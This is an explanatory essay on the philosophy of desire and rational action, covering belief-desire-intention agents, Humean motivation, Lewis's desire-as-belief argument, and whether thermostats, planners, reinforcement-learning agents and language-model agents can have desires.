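# Do artificial agents need desires? Rational action, conflicting and unattainable desires, and when to give up a goal

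## Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

In the philosophy of action, an agent is something that acts in order to bring about an outcome. People are agents, and many accounts also include animals and some machines. Philosophers usually explain an action by citing the agent's belief about how things are and its desire for how they might be. From the 1980s, computer scientists used this vocabulary to design programs that have to act while the world changes around them. They added intentions and called the results belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Many of these programs contain beliefs, goals and plans, but nothing that a philosopher would recognise as a desire. It is disputed whether they need desires.

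### Four states in one example

Nadia wants to spend six weeks in Patagonia this winter. She also wants to save for a deposit on a flat, and she knows that the trip would use up her savings. Her employer refuses her request for six weeks' leave. She could resign, but then she could not pay for the trip. Nadia still wants to see Patagonia, but she stops comparing flights. She works out that she can save £400 a month, sets up a standing order for payday and gives the matter no more thought.

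A *belief* is a state that represents how things are and should change when the facts turn out otherwise. Nadia believed she could get the leave, and it would be a mistake for her to keep believing it after her employer's reply.

A *desire* is a state that favours an outcome. It may conflict with the agent's other desires, and the agent may be unable to bring the outcome about. Nadia's desires conflict because she believes the cost prevents her from satisfying both. If an aunt offered to pay for the trip, the conflict would disappear without either desire changing. Since the refusal, her desire to go this winter is also *unattainable*, meaning she believes no available action can bring the trip about.

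A *goal* is an outcome the agent has selected to pursue. An agent's goals must be jointly consistent, and the agent must believe that it can achieve them. Saving for the deposit meets both conditions. The trip fails the second, so Nadia can still desire it but cannot have it as a goal. Believing that something is possible does not make it a goal either. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff, 2013), a 1991 conference paper that went online much later, describes a congressman who believes that he could retire from politics but does not take the idea seriously, and so has no goal of retiring.

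An *intention* is a goal or plan that the agent has settled on and does not keep reconsidering. The standing order is part of Nadia's intention. On the next payday she does not reconsider whether a flat is worth £400 a month, and this resistance to reconsidering is her *commitment* to the plan.

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their *direction of fit*. A belief ought to match the world, while a person with a desire wants the world to match it. A bank statement and a household budget can differ in the same way even when they list the same figures. If the household spent more from its account than those figures show, the statement is wrong and the bank should correct it, but the budget may be fine and the household has overspent.

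Nadia had to give up her belief about her leave because it was false. Her employer's refusal is no evidence against her desire, because desires are neither true nor false. Concluding that her employer was bound to relent because she wanted the trip so much would be *wishful thinking*, which gets the direction of fit backwards. Goals and intentions have the same direction of fit as desires, but beliefs constrain them more tightly. An agent that comes to believe an outcome is unattainable has to stop treating it as a goal.

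The definition of desire used here is thin because philosophers do not agree on a fuller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists what typically happens when someone, Nora, wants tea. She makes some or feels the urge to, she finds the thought of it pleasant, she keeps thinking about it, and it seems to her a good idea. Each main theory treats one of these effects as the essence of desire and the rest as accompaniments. According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Unattainable desires are awkward for that theory. The encyclopedia's examples include the desire never to have been born and the desire that pi be a rational number, and it is hard to see what actions someone with these desires would be disposed to take. A defender of the theory can reply that these are only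 wishes, or that the disposition exists but sensible people hardly ever act on it. The thin definition counts wishes as desires but leaves open whether they are useful to the agent that has them.

### What an intention settles

Most designers of BDI agents take their distinction between desire and intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In a 1990 passage reproduced in *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions* (Payne, 2017), Bratman considers whether to play basketball in the afternoon. His desire to play is "merely a potential influencer of my conduct this afternoon", and it has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, the matter is settled. He normally doesn't need to keep weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon arrives he will normally just play.

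Bratman observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes settle in advance on one of several conflicting options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe. This suggests that an intention is more than the strongest desire. If Nadia had wanted a car as much as a flat, the strength of her desires could not explain why she now saves for the flat, but her decision to get the flat would.

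Intentions also have to be consistent with one another and with what the agent believes, while desires do not. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe Bratman's example of a video game in which an ambidextrous player, with a gun in each hand, can fire at two targets at the same time. The aim is to hit either target, and the game shuts down if both are about to be hit together. The player fires at both anyway, since the better chance of hitting one is worth the small risk of a shutdown. The player can reasonably want to hit the left target and also want to hit the right one. Bratman denies, however, that the player *intends* to hit both, and the player doesn't intend to hit one in particular rather than the other. The notes add that intentions are under voluntary control; Nadia can decide to save, but she cannot stop wanting Patagonia by deciding to.

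An intention then affects what the agent thinks about. Rao and Georgeff take two such effects from Bratman. A prior intention gives the agent problems to solve. Having decided to save £400 a month, Nadia must work out what to spend less on. It also rules out options that conflict with it, so when a friend proposes an expensive skiing weekend, she can decline without comparing the pleasures of skiing with those of owning a flat. For an agent with limited time to think, ruling out options in this way is most of the benefit of having intentions.

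Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a suitable belief, rather than a separate kind of state. He argues against critics who hold that such pairs cannot explain basic facts about intending. If he is right, someone building an agent needs fewer kinds of state than Bratman supposed. But some desires would still have to settle what the agent will do, and these would still differ from desires that are competing.

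### The BDI loop

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give engineering reasons for building beliefs, desires and intentions into a machine. Their example is OASIS, a system for managing aircraft arrivals that was then on trial at Sydney airport, with up to seventy or eighty software agents running at once. No single reading shows the whole wind field, so the system needs beliefs, a store of information that it updates as readings come in. Its objectives may include landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway, and it may be unable to achieve them all. Its desires are its information about these objectives and their priorities.

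The case for intentions rests on how quickly conditions change. A system that followed decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, would choose again whenever conditions changed, but they might change again before it finished calculating. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, runs to completion whatever happens. Rao and Georgeff propose a compromise in which the system stores the outcome of its last choice as an intention and reconsiders it only occasionally. In OASIS, the agent that schedules landings keeps to its sequence when the wind shifts, as long as the next aircraft may still make its slot.

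Their design is a loop. Suppose one of the agents is responsible for a single aircraft, and a report of stronger headwinds has just come in.

1. The agent reads its queue of events and generates options. It could ask the pilot to change speed, for example, or to shorten the flight path.
2. It deliberates, which means that it selects some of these options to adopt.
3. It updates its intentions by adding the options it has selected.
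4. It acts, if it has an intention to perform some basic action at this moment.
5. It takes in any external events that occurred in the meantime, such as a new radar position.
6. It drops what has succeeded. Once the aircraft has landed, both the desire to land it and the intention to do so disappear.
7. It drops what has become impossible, again from the desires as well as the intentions.

Then the agent returns to the first step. Rao and Georgeff present this version as an idealisation because the logical reasoning it requires is not computable. Their working systems simplify it by storing ready-made plans, each with a triggering event and a condition under which the agent may use the plan.

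Desires have a small part in this. The written procedure generates options from the queue of events and explicitly mentions desires only when it deletes some of them, although the other steps can consult them. Rao and Georgeff also allow that a program might compute its objectives on the spot and never store them, though they think it must store its beliefs. Because of the seventh step, an agent built to this pattern would lose Nadia's desire to see Patagonia in the same cycle in which it learned of the refusal. It could hold an unattainable desire only until it noticed that the desire was unattainable.

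In the version of the loop that Payne teaches, the agent computes a set of "desires" from its current beliefs and intentions on each pass, then filters that set to get its new intentions. These desires are candidates for action, and the agent replaces them the next time it generates options. The programmer builds the criteria for proposing candidates into the function that generates them, and the agent has no separate record of those criteria.

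### The words "goal" and "desire"

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002), in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, call desires "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity". They find that most formal models of BDI agents contain either desires or goals, seldom both, and that the modellers therefore say little about how an agent gets from one to the other. In their proposal, the agent first weighs its desires against its obligations and the norms of its society to arrive at a consistent set of goals, then looks for means to those goals and forms intentions.

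The history of the field supports them, although the founding report on BDI logic does mention desires, contrary to what they write. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) remark that desires can be inconsistent, and they define goals as chosen desires that are consistent and that the agent believes achievable. But their formal language has symbols only for belief, goal and intention, so it does not represent the desires that were not chosen. In the 1995 paper, the symbol previously used for goals stands for desires. A footnote there says that desires, unlike goals, may be incompatible with one another, but the logic a few pages later requires them to be consistent. The guide to Jadex, a toolkit for programming BDI agents, introduces belief, desire and intention as Bratman's three concepts, then describes an execution model based on beliefs, goals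 and plans.

Other papers use these terms differently. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, give an agent a database of beliefs and a database of intentions, but none of desires. Their household robot, Bobby, has the "goal" of buying groceries in the morning and buying cleaning equipment in the afternoon, while believing that its budget will not cover both. *Rationale behind the concept of goal* gives goals, desires and intentions a single analysis instead of separate roles.

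So "the agent's goals are inconsistent" may describe a fault in one author's system and a normal state in another's. From here on, this report uses these words with the meanings they had in Nadia's case, even where a cited author uses them differently. Bobby's two errands are conflicting desires, and at most one of them can become a goal. The "desires" of the 1995 logic have to be consistent, so in these terms they are goals or something very close to them.

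### Three claims about desire

The claim that an artificial agent needs desires can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

It can mean that *action requires desire*, so that beliefs alone never move an agent to act. If every state that moves an agent counts as a desire, this is true almost by definition, and Nadia's standing order proves that she has one. The claim is open to challenge if "desire" means something narrower. Dignum and colleagues point out that someone can intend to finish a paper over the weekend while desiring not to work that weekend, though they doubt that anyone intends something without any motivation.

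A different claim is that *a rational agent benefits from holding conflicting or unattainable desires*. This could be false even if all action requires desire, since consistent, achievable desires might be enough to act on. Designers disagree most about this claim. Some think consistent goals are sufficient, and decision theorists have long questioned whether an agent needs separate beliefs, desires and intentions when it could rank all outcomes on a single numerical scale, a *utility function*. To answer them, a defender of desires has to identify something that the extra states let an agent do. Nadia's case suggests one possibility. If her employer relents in March, she still wants to go and can take up the trip at once, whereas an agent that deleted the desire in January would have to acquire it again. However, an agent that keeps such desires has to maintain them while they are idle,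 and perhaps faces a constant temptation to wishful thinking.

The final claim is that desires explain when an agent should persist with a goal and when it should drop it. Dignum and colleagues mention a person whose goal is to earn money and who then wins a lottery. The winnings were not earned, and earning money is still possible, so neither of the last two steps of the 1995 loop would remove the goal, even though the person no longer has a reason to pursue it. An agent could notice this if it recorded what each goal was for, its *supporting reason*. But a supporting reason may be a higher goal or an instruction as easily as a desire. A robot sent out for groceries can turn back when its owner cancels the order, and the robot need not have wanted the groceries to do so.

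## Whether action requires desire

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Nadia can work out from her beliefs what a flat costs and how long it will take to save for one, but on Hume's view she will do nothing about it unless she wants a flat or something a flat would give her. Philosophers call this the Humean theory of motivation.

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu distinguishes two claims within the theory. The first is that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change what someone desires only if a desire is among its premises. Someone could accept that action requires desire and still think that people sometimes reason their way to a new desire from beliefs alone.

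### Smith's argument

Michael Smith's *Reason and Desire* (1988) gives the best-known modern argument that action requires a desire, which starts from what it is to have a motive. The steps below use "aim" where Smith writes "goal", because "goal" can suggest that the agent has selected the outcome or believes it can be achieved, and Smith requires neither.

1. An agent that acts for a motivating reason, meaning a reason that actually moves it, has an aim.
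2. To have an aim is to be in a state that the world should fit. If the world does not fit it, that is a ground for changing the world and no ground for changing the state.
3. Only desires are states of this kind.
4. So an agent that acts for a motivating reason has a desire.

The first premise covers only what an agent does for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who becomes so nervous that he serves that way. His belief caused the double fault, but he was not aiming at one. Smith can therefore agree that beliefs cause behaviour, since he denies only that they supply aims. Some philosophers use "motivating reason" differently. In *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, it means whatever makes an action seem right or appealing to the agent, such as the fact that a new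 car will be fun to drive. This reason is a fact about the car, not a state of the buyer. But someone who buys the car for this reason still aims to get it, so the premise still holds with a small change of wording.

The second premise relies on the metaphor of direction of fit, which Smith's later work tries to replace with a description of how beliefs and desires behave. A belief tends to disappear when the agent perceives that things are not as it believes, while a desire tends to last when the agent perceives that things are not as it desires, and to dispose the agent to change them. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, defends the Humean picture of action but thinks that this description fails. As Hume noticed, some desires fade when their object is absent, as when someone who has moved abroad gradually stops wanting an old partner back. Beliefs can also survive a contrary perception.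 People who know about refraction still believe that a stick half under water is straight, even though it looks bent.

Petersson also considers an automatic pilot that steers by satellite, with a map and a destination programmed into it. The map and the destination both make the rudder respond to incoming signals in a pre-set way, and an engineer could describe them as one steering state, even though it is natural to compare the map to a belief and the destination to a desire. Petersson suspects that direction of fit appeals to Humeans because it expresses a norm, roughly that our most basic desires do not have to match the facts. The second premise is plausible if we read it as a norm, since Nadia makes no mistake in aiming to own a flat that she does not yet own. But a norm about how an agent should respond to a mismatch does not show what internal states the agent has.

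Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. If only desires have their direction of fit, then Nadia's goal of having a deposit and her intention to save, which share it, must count as desires too. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, observe that philosophers usually explain desire's direction of fit in terms of motivation, saying that when the world does not match a desire, the person should act to change the world. On that reading, it is unsurprising that every motive involves a desire. An early reply to Smith, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), objects that his arguments neither identify the central issue between the two sides nor settle it.

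Other critics think that a single state can be both a belief and a motive. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists the defenders of these "besires" as one of the two main camps opposed to the Humean theory. Suppose Ravi believes that he ought to visit his mother in hospital. He would give up this belief if he learned that she had gone home, so it has to fit the facts. While he has it, it also moves him to visit her. This is consistent because the belief has to fit the facts about whether he *ought* to visit, and it moves him to make it true that he *does* visit. A Humean can reply that Ravi might become depressed and still believe that he ought to visit without any inclination to go. If the belief can outlast the inclination, they look like two states that usually occur together.

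### Reasoning one's way to a desire

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that a desire underlies every intentional action but denies that this supports Hume. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us. Others, in words that Smith quotes, are "arrived at by decision and after deliberation". If Nadia goes to the dentist because she realises that a neglected tooth will hurt next year, we can say that she wants to go, but we say so because she is going for that reason. On Nagel's view, her desire to go need not have existed beforehand and caused her to go.

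A Humean can answer that it does not matter how we found out about the desire. If Nadia does want to go, she is in a state that the world should fit, which is all Smith's conclusion requires.

Nagel suggests that a belief can motivate a desire. Smith replies that a person with a motive for acquiring a desire would need a further aim that the desire served, and he has argued that beliefs do not supply aims. But beliefs could *explain* a desire without being motives for it. Someone who believes that it is Sunday, and that the bank is closed on Sundays, will conclude that the bank is closed. Those two beliefs explain her conclusion, but they are not her motives for drawing it. If she did have a motive for believing that the bank was closed, we would suspect her of wishful thinking. A belief might rationally lead to a desire in the same way, and the desire, rather than the belief, would then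 motivate the person to act.

Whether this ever happens is a separate question, and Smith thinks Humeans have been too quick to rule it out. He describes someone who wants to buy a Picasso and believes the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy that painting. The man is irrational, though there may be nothing wrong with his beliefs or how he reasons from one to another. There must therefore be rational norms for forming a new desire from a desire and a belief. (The example also shows that a desire and a belief are not enough for action if the agent cannot put them together.) Korsgaard asks why there could not also be norms for forming a desire from beliefs alone.

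Ordinary cases do not settle whether a belief can produce a desire by itself. Nagel imagines someone who realises that his heel is on a man's gouty toe and wants to move his foot. The realisation alone may have produced this desire, or, as Donald Davidson suggested, we may be taking for granted a background desire, such as a desire that other people not be in pain. Smith compares a theory on which reason leads straight from the belief to the desire with one on which every rational person already has the background desire. Both can explain why someone might leave his heel where it is, since he may not have noticed the toe, or rage or depression may have stopped him from being fully rational. Similarly, a programmer could store a general desire that people not be in pain or write a rule that creates a desire to move whenever the agent believes it is hurting someone, and the two programs could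 behave identically.

Smith sees no conflict between a Humean view of motivation and the view that reason can require people to have certain desires. He still thought Hume was right about motivation when he looked back on his book *The Moral Problem* in 2024, and he still defended a form of moral rationalism, according to which moral requirements are requirements of reason.

### Judging that something is good

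John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon go further than Nagel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that judging something to be good or obligatory can lead to action independently of any prior desire. They object to defining a desire as a disposition to act, because then someone who acts from duty would be in the same kind of state as someone who acts from a craving.

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) gives a good example in support of the view that belief can motivate action without desire, before arguing against that view. Your department must choose between two candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is an old friend, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that would be the better outcome. It looks as if a belief about what is good has moved you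 to act against all your desires.

Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, since you take pleasure in the prospect. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but it can still move you. This reply is consistent, but if a desire need not involve any enthusiasm or pleasure, critics will ask the Humean how a cold desire differs from the judgement that hiring Meane would be good.

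The encyclopedia describes several ways for a Humean to respond. A Humean can argue from a general theory of belief that no mere belief could have this effect. Or they can concede that a desire is more than a disposition to act, and add something that judgements of goodness lack, such as a disposition to feel pleasure. But a Humean who adds pleasure has to say that your vote for Meane involved no desire, or else find some pleasure in it. Lewis's formal argument, below, offers a third response.

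Gregory (2022) argues in *Desire as Belief* that desires are beliefs, a view he acknowledges is highly unorthodox. He holds that to desire something is to believe that you have a normative reason to bring it about, that is, a reason that counts in favour of doing so. Action can still require desire on this view, but because desires are beliefs, an agent with the right beliefs about its reasons would need nothing more.

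Humeans have several objections. A rat wants to get away from a cat, but it probably has no beliefs about reasons. A smoker may want another cigarette even though she is convinced that there is no good reason to have one. And beliefs and desires seem to have opposite directions of fit. This last objection is the easiest to answer, and the reply is the same as for Ravi's belief about visiting his mother. The belief "I have a reason to bring this about" has to fit the facts, while the outcome is for the agent to bring about. A defender of Gregory's view can also say that the smoker does believe she has *some* reason to smoke, because she would enjoy it, even if she has much better reasons not to. Unattainable desires look harder to accommodate. Nadia still wants to spend this winter in Patagonia, but it would be odd for her to believe she has a reason to bring about something she knows she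 cannot.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis tried to prove that desires cannot match beliefs about goodness in the way that some anti-Humeans need. His target is the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let G be the proposition that A is good. Write P(G) for the agent's confidence in G, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V(A) for how strongly it desires A, on the same scale. The thesis is that

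V(A) = P(G),

and that this continues to hold as the agent learns new things.

In the decision theory that Lewis uses, V(A) is an average. The agent considers all the ways in which A might come about and weights the value of each by how probable it would be if A were true. Possibilities in which A is false do not enter the average. If the agent learns that A is true, it rules out only those possibilities, so V(A) stays the same. Its confidence in G, however, is now P(G given A), its earlier confidence in G on the supposition that A is true. For the thesis to hold both before and after, it must be the case that

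P(G given A) = P(G).

In other words, A and G must be independent, so learning that Meane got the job gives the agent no evidence about whether this was good.

But learning can make independent propositions dependent. Suppose A and G are independent, with P(A) = 0.5 and P(G) = 0.4. A reliable colleague then says, "Either Meane has got the job, or it would have been good if Meane had." The agent has learned "A or G", so it rules out the case in which both are false and scales up the probabilities of the other three.

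| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| A and G both true | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| A true, G false | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| A false, G true | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| A and G both false | 0.3 | 0 |

The agent's confidence in G rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. But the remark ruled out only a possibility in which A was false, so the proportions among the possibilities in which A is true have not changed, and P(G given A) and V(A) are both still 0.4. The agent now believes A to be good to degree 0.57 but desires it to degree 0.4, which contradicts the thesis.

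The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Learning "A or G" divides P(G) by the probability of "A or G", so it raises P(G) for any agent that regards both A and G as open questions. The thesis could therefore hold only for agents that had already settled at least one of these questions.

The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way, that G means the same thing before and after the remark, and that A is either good or not good, with nothing in between. It also assumes that how much an agent should desire A depends only on what is likely if A is true. Critics have questioned most of these assumptions.

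Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, rejects the thesis but thinks that anti-Humeans never needed it. He argues that both sides should say that a rational person desires something in proportion to its *expected* goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. One way to calculate expected goodness in the example is to count a good outcome as 1 and any other outcome as 0, then average over the cases in which Meane gets the job. This gives 0.4 both before and after the remark, so it does not conflict with V(A). *Desire Expectation Invariance* also defends a link between desire and expected goodness, and argues that the same reasoning vindicates a form of desire-as-belief with several levels of goodness.

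*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) proves a stronger version of Lewis's result and suggests three ways around it. An anti-Humean could adopt a causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than what it is evidence for. They could also say that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express what anti-Humeans believe. Whether causal decision theory is enough is disputed, because similar proofs are possible in some versions of it.

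Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, focus instead on the assumption that G keeps its meaning. If what is good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, then "A is good" can express different propositions before and after the colleague's remark, much as "it is raining here" changes its meaning when the speaker travels. The two values of P(G) would then be probabilities of different propositions. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, claims that one of the argument's essential assumptions is false by Lewis's own principles, whereas most critics accept that the argument is sound and try to limit its implications.

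Lewis's proof gives Humeans a good argument against the claim that strength of desire equals confidence in goodness, but even if it is sound, it doesn't show that beliefs never motivate. Nagel can still say that beliefs give rise to desires. Gregory's view is also compatible with the result if the strength of a desire depends on how strong the agent thinks its reason is, rather than how sure it is that it has one.

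### An agent with no desires

We can also test whether action requires desire by removing all of an agent's desires. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2010) does this in a logic for planning with beliefs and desires. The agent can move three blocks on a table. If it desires block *a* to end up on block *b*, the logic allows only plans that put it there. Each desire acts as a constraint, so adding desires reduces the number of acceptable plans. If the agent has no desires, "any feasible plan is allowed". It may put *a* on *b*, take it off again, or move blocks a hundred times. Any feasible plan is also allowed if the agent's only desire is for *a* to be on *b* already, because no plan can change the present.

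Lewis writes that people with no desires to serve would likewise never be moved more to do one thing than another, and whatever they did would be unmotivated. On both accounts, an agent without desires would have no reason to choose one plan over the others, though neither Lewis nor Thomason claims it would be unable to move.

This is a good argument that something has to favour some outcomes over others, but it need not be a separate desire. Thomason explains that traditional planning programs receive their goals as part of the problem and never judge any of them unworthy. Such a program has a goal and no stored desires, but it still favours some feasible plans over others. A utility function could also favour some outcomes over others, and it could settle conflicts that desires alone cannot. When two desires conflict, Thomason's logic can produce a plan for each, and he suggests using utilities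 to choose between them.

A program could even work without ranking outcomes. It could carry out the shortest feasible plan, or pick a feasible plan at random. It would move blocks, but not in order to bring anything about. So if "action" means behaviour for the sake of an outcome, an agent needs a state that favours that outcome, and a goal is enough.

### Thin and thick desires

Much of this dispute depends on how broadly philosophers define "desire". In the *thin* sense, a desire is any state that directs an agent towards an outcome. According to PhilPapers, philosophers often use the word in this fairly technical way, to mean any motivational state. In the *thick* sense, a desire is a distinct kind of state that an agent could lack while still having goals, intentions and judgements about what is good. Philosophers who accept thick desires disagree about what distinguishes them from other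 states, and pleasure is one candidate. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* draws a similar distinction between a weak and a strong sense of wanting.

Smith's argument supports the claim that action requires desire only in the thin sense of "desire". His third premise, that nothing except a desire has the right direction of fit, is true only if "desire" covers goals, intentions and the cold desire to hire the best candidate. In the thick sense the premise is false, because Nadia's intention to save also has that direction of fit. A planning program with one goal and no other motivational states meets the thin requirement.

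His argument also starts from what an agent does, so it applies only to desires the agent acts on. Nadia wants to go to Patagonia but is doing nothing about it, so no argument about what action requires can show that she needs this desire, or that an artificial agent would need one like it.

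## Whether artificial systems can have desires

A planning program with one goal has a desire in the thin sense. Whether a machine could have one in the thick sense depends on which account of desire is right.

### Five accounts of desire

The most widely held account, which Lauria and Deonna call *motivational*, treats a desire for an outcome as a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the definition mentions beliefs. If any disposition to act were enough, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter.

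Ruth Millikan and David Papineau define a desire by its function, which is to produce action. A desire that never leads to action can still have this function, just as a smoke alarm that never goes off is still for detecting smoke. Their account also explains why a tennis player's belief that he will double-fault is not a desire to do so, even if it makes him double-fault, because producing double faults is not the belief's function.

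Galen Strawson instead connects desire with pleasure. On his view, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened and displeasure when it seems not to have. Critics reply that pleasure seems more like an effect of getting what one wants, and that a cause cannot be the same thing as its effect.

Other philosophers think that to desire something is to see it as good. Lewis's proof targets the view that desires are beliefs about goodness. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid this objection by treating desires as appearances of goodness, which are more like perceptions than beliefs. On their view, someone who believes that a trip to the dentist would be good doesn't want to go if it doesn't seem good to her at all.

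Timothy Schroeder bases his account of desire on neuroscience. The brain's reward system, which releases dopamine, drives an unconscious kind of learning. Carolyn Morillo thinks that the activity of this system is pleasure. Schroeder replies that it only causes pleasure, and his view is supported by the fact that rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes. He concludes that to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. An odd consequence is that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to try to bring them about.

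### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's best-known argument against the motivational account is the story of the Weather Watchers, from his book *Mental Reality* (1994). A blog post, *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), quotes it while discussing an essay by Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who defend the account. The Weather Watchers are intelligent, sentient creatures, rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have thoughts, emotions and desires but cannot act. A Weather Watcher that longs for sun tomorrow has a desire but no disposition to do anything about it.

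The natural reply is that the creature *would* bring about the sunshine if it could. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* argues that this reply makes the account too easy to defend. A disposition shows itself under certain conditions, as a fragile glass breaks when someone drops it. If we could add any condition, we could call a steel ball fragile because it would break if it were made of glass. Similarly, if the conditions can include having abilities that the creature's whole species lacks, we can find a disposition to match any desire.

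The functional account has trouble with the story too, because if no Weather Watcher ever acted, it is hard to see how any of their states could have acquired the function of producing action. Defenders of either account can say that the creatures only *wish* for sun, but "wish" seems a weak word for the attitude of a Weather Watcher who might think about the sun all day and be miserable when it rains.

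The Weather Watchers' desires about the weather are all unattainable in the sense used here. Their story is a reason to count unattainable desires as real desires, but it doesn't show what such desires consist in. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, but he finds little argument for the further claim that wanting is essentially connected with pleasure.

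### Four artificial systems

A thermostat is the simplest candidate. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour can be predicted that way, so they accept that a thermostat is an agent. But they deny that it wants the room to be comfortable, because it will not close the blinds on a hot day, and it will turn on the air conditioning in a cool room if the sun falls on its thermometer. At most, it wants to send a signal when the thermometer reaches a certain reading. Even this attributes too much to it if desiring an outcome means being disposed to take *whatever* actions one believes would achieve it, because a thermostat has only one action and no beliefs about alternatives.

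Thomason's planner fits that definition better. If its goal is for block *a* to be on block *b* and someone rearranges the table, it finds a different sequence of moves. However, it does not evaluate whether the goal is worth achieving, feels nothing when it succeeds, and does not learn.

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that receives a numerical reward after it acts, while a training procedure adjusts it to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Some of these agents learn only which action to take in each situation. Others learn to predict the results of their actions and choose accordingly, which brings them closer to having desires on the motivational account. Schroeder's account ties desire to learning from reward, but it requires the agent's own representations of an outcome to drive that learning. If a separate program calculates the reward, the agent may not represent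 what earned it. Most reinforcement-learning agents also stop learning when their developers put them to use. On Schroeder's account, any desires they had would then disappear, even if their behavior didn't change.

A language-model agent combines a large language model with a program that lets it observe, remember, make plans and use tools. Developers train the model first to predict text and then to produce responses that score well. If the agent is told to book a train ticket and the first website is down, it may try a second, so it has at least a temporary disposition to get the ticket. It can also write that one outcome would be better than another, but whether this involves *judging* anything to be good is disputed. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the idea that language models have something like a human psychology against several sceptical arguments, but they call some of the data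 "not decisive".

| Account of desire | Thermostat | Planner with a given goal | Reinforcement-learning agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Only if beliefs are unnecessary | Yes, towards its goal | Yes, if it chooses by predicted results | Yes, towards its current task |
| Function of producing action | Yes, if designers can confer functions | Yes, if designers can confer functions | Yes, if training can confer functions | Yes, if training or instructions can confer functions |
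| Disposition to pleasure | No | No | No good evidence | No good evidence |
| Appearance or judgement of goodness | No | No | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Driving reward-based learning | No | No | Perhaps during training | Perhaps during training |

Artificial systems best fit the two accounts that define desire by its connection with action, and a goal can satisfy both. A sophisticated model of the world does little to help them fit the other accounts. The essay *Desire homuncularism* compares the goals of the Go program AlphaGo to a thermostat's, despite the complexity of its model of the game, and suggests that the same may be true of language models. It borrows Keith Frankish's phrase "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" to mean that language models represent a great deal but want nothing.

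### Reward and what a trained system wants

A reinforcement-learning agent does not necessarily want reward. The reward signal is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the agent, and the finished agent may contain nothing that represents it. The same goes for language models. Developers often train a separate "reward model" to score responses, then use its scores to train the language model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, warn against confusing these scores with the language model's own values.

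Jebari and Lundborg discuss an example from the physicist Max Tegmark. A program moves a character around a maze and earns points when the character saves sheep. A wolf can kill the character, and the program learns to avoid the wolf. Tegmark thinks the program has acquired a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned which sequence of moves earns the most points, and that it would not avoid a different predator in the same maze.

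This is a good test for a desire to stay alive, but they also claim that the program aims to maximise its score, which needs a test too. Suppose the programmers remove the score after training and the program plays exactly as before. The score explains how the program came to play this way, but nothing in its play suggests that it is trying to earn points.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes how an observer can look for a trained agent's dispositions without knowing how it was rewarded. The observer sorts the agent's situations into types that people can understand, then records how often the agent takes each action in each type and what happens next. The observer then proposes a desire, such as a desire to deliver soup, and measures how well the agent's behaviour fits it. If much of the behaviour shows no apparent intention, the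 observer can propose further desires or describe the situations differently. This is better than guessing because a wrong guess should fit badly. But the method detects patterns of action, so even a perfect fit would establish only a desire in the thin sense.

### Whether a machine can acquire new desires by itself

Jebari and Lundborg think that machines can learn new beliefs by themselves but cannot acquire fundamentally new desires in the same way. Their argument begins with direction of fit. You can correct and extend your beliefs by observing the world, for example by looking out of the window to check whether it is raining. But nothing you see there can show you that you should *want* rain. You will come to want it only if you already want something connected with it, such as a good harvest. A new desire must therefore derive from an existing one or come from an outside influence,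 such as a programmer or natural selection.

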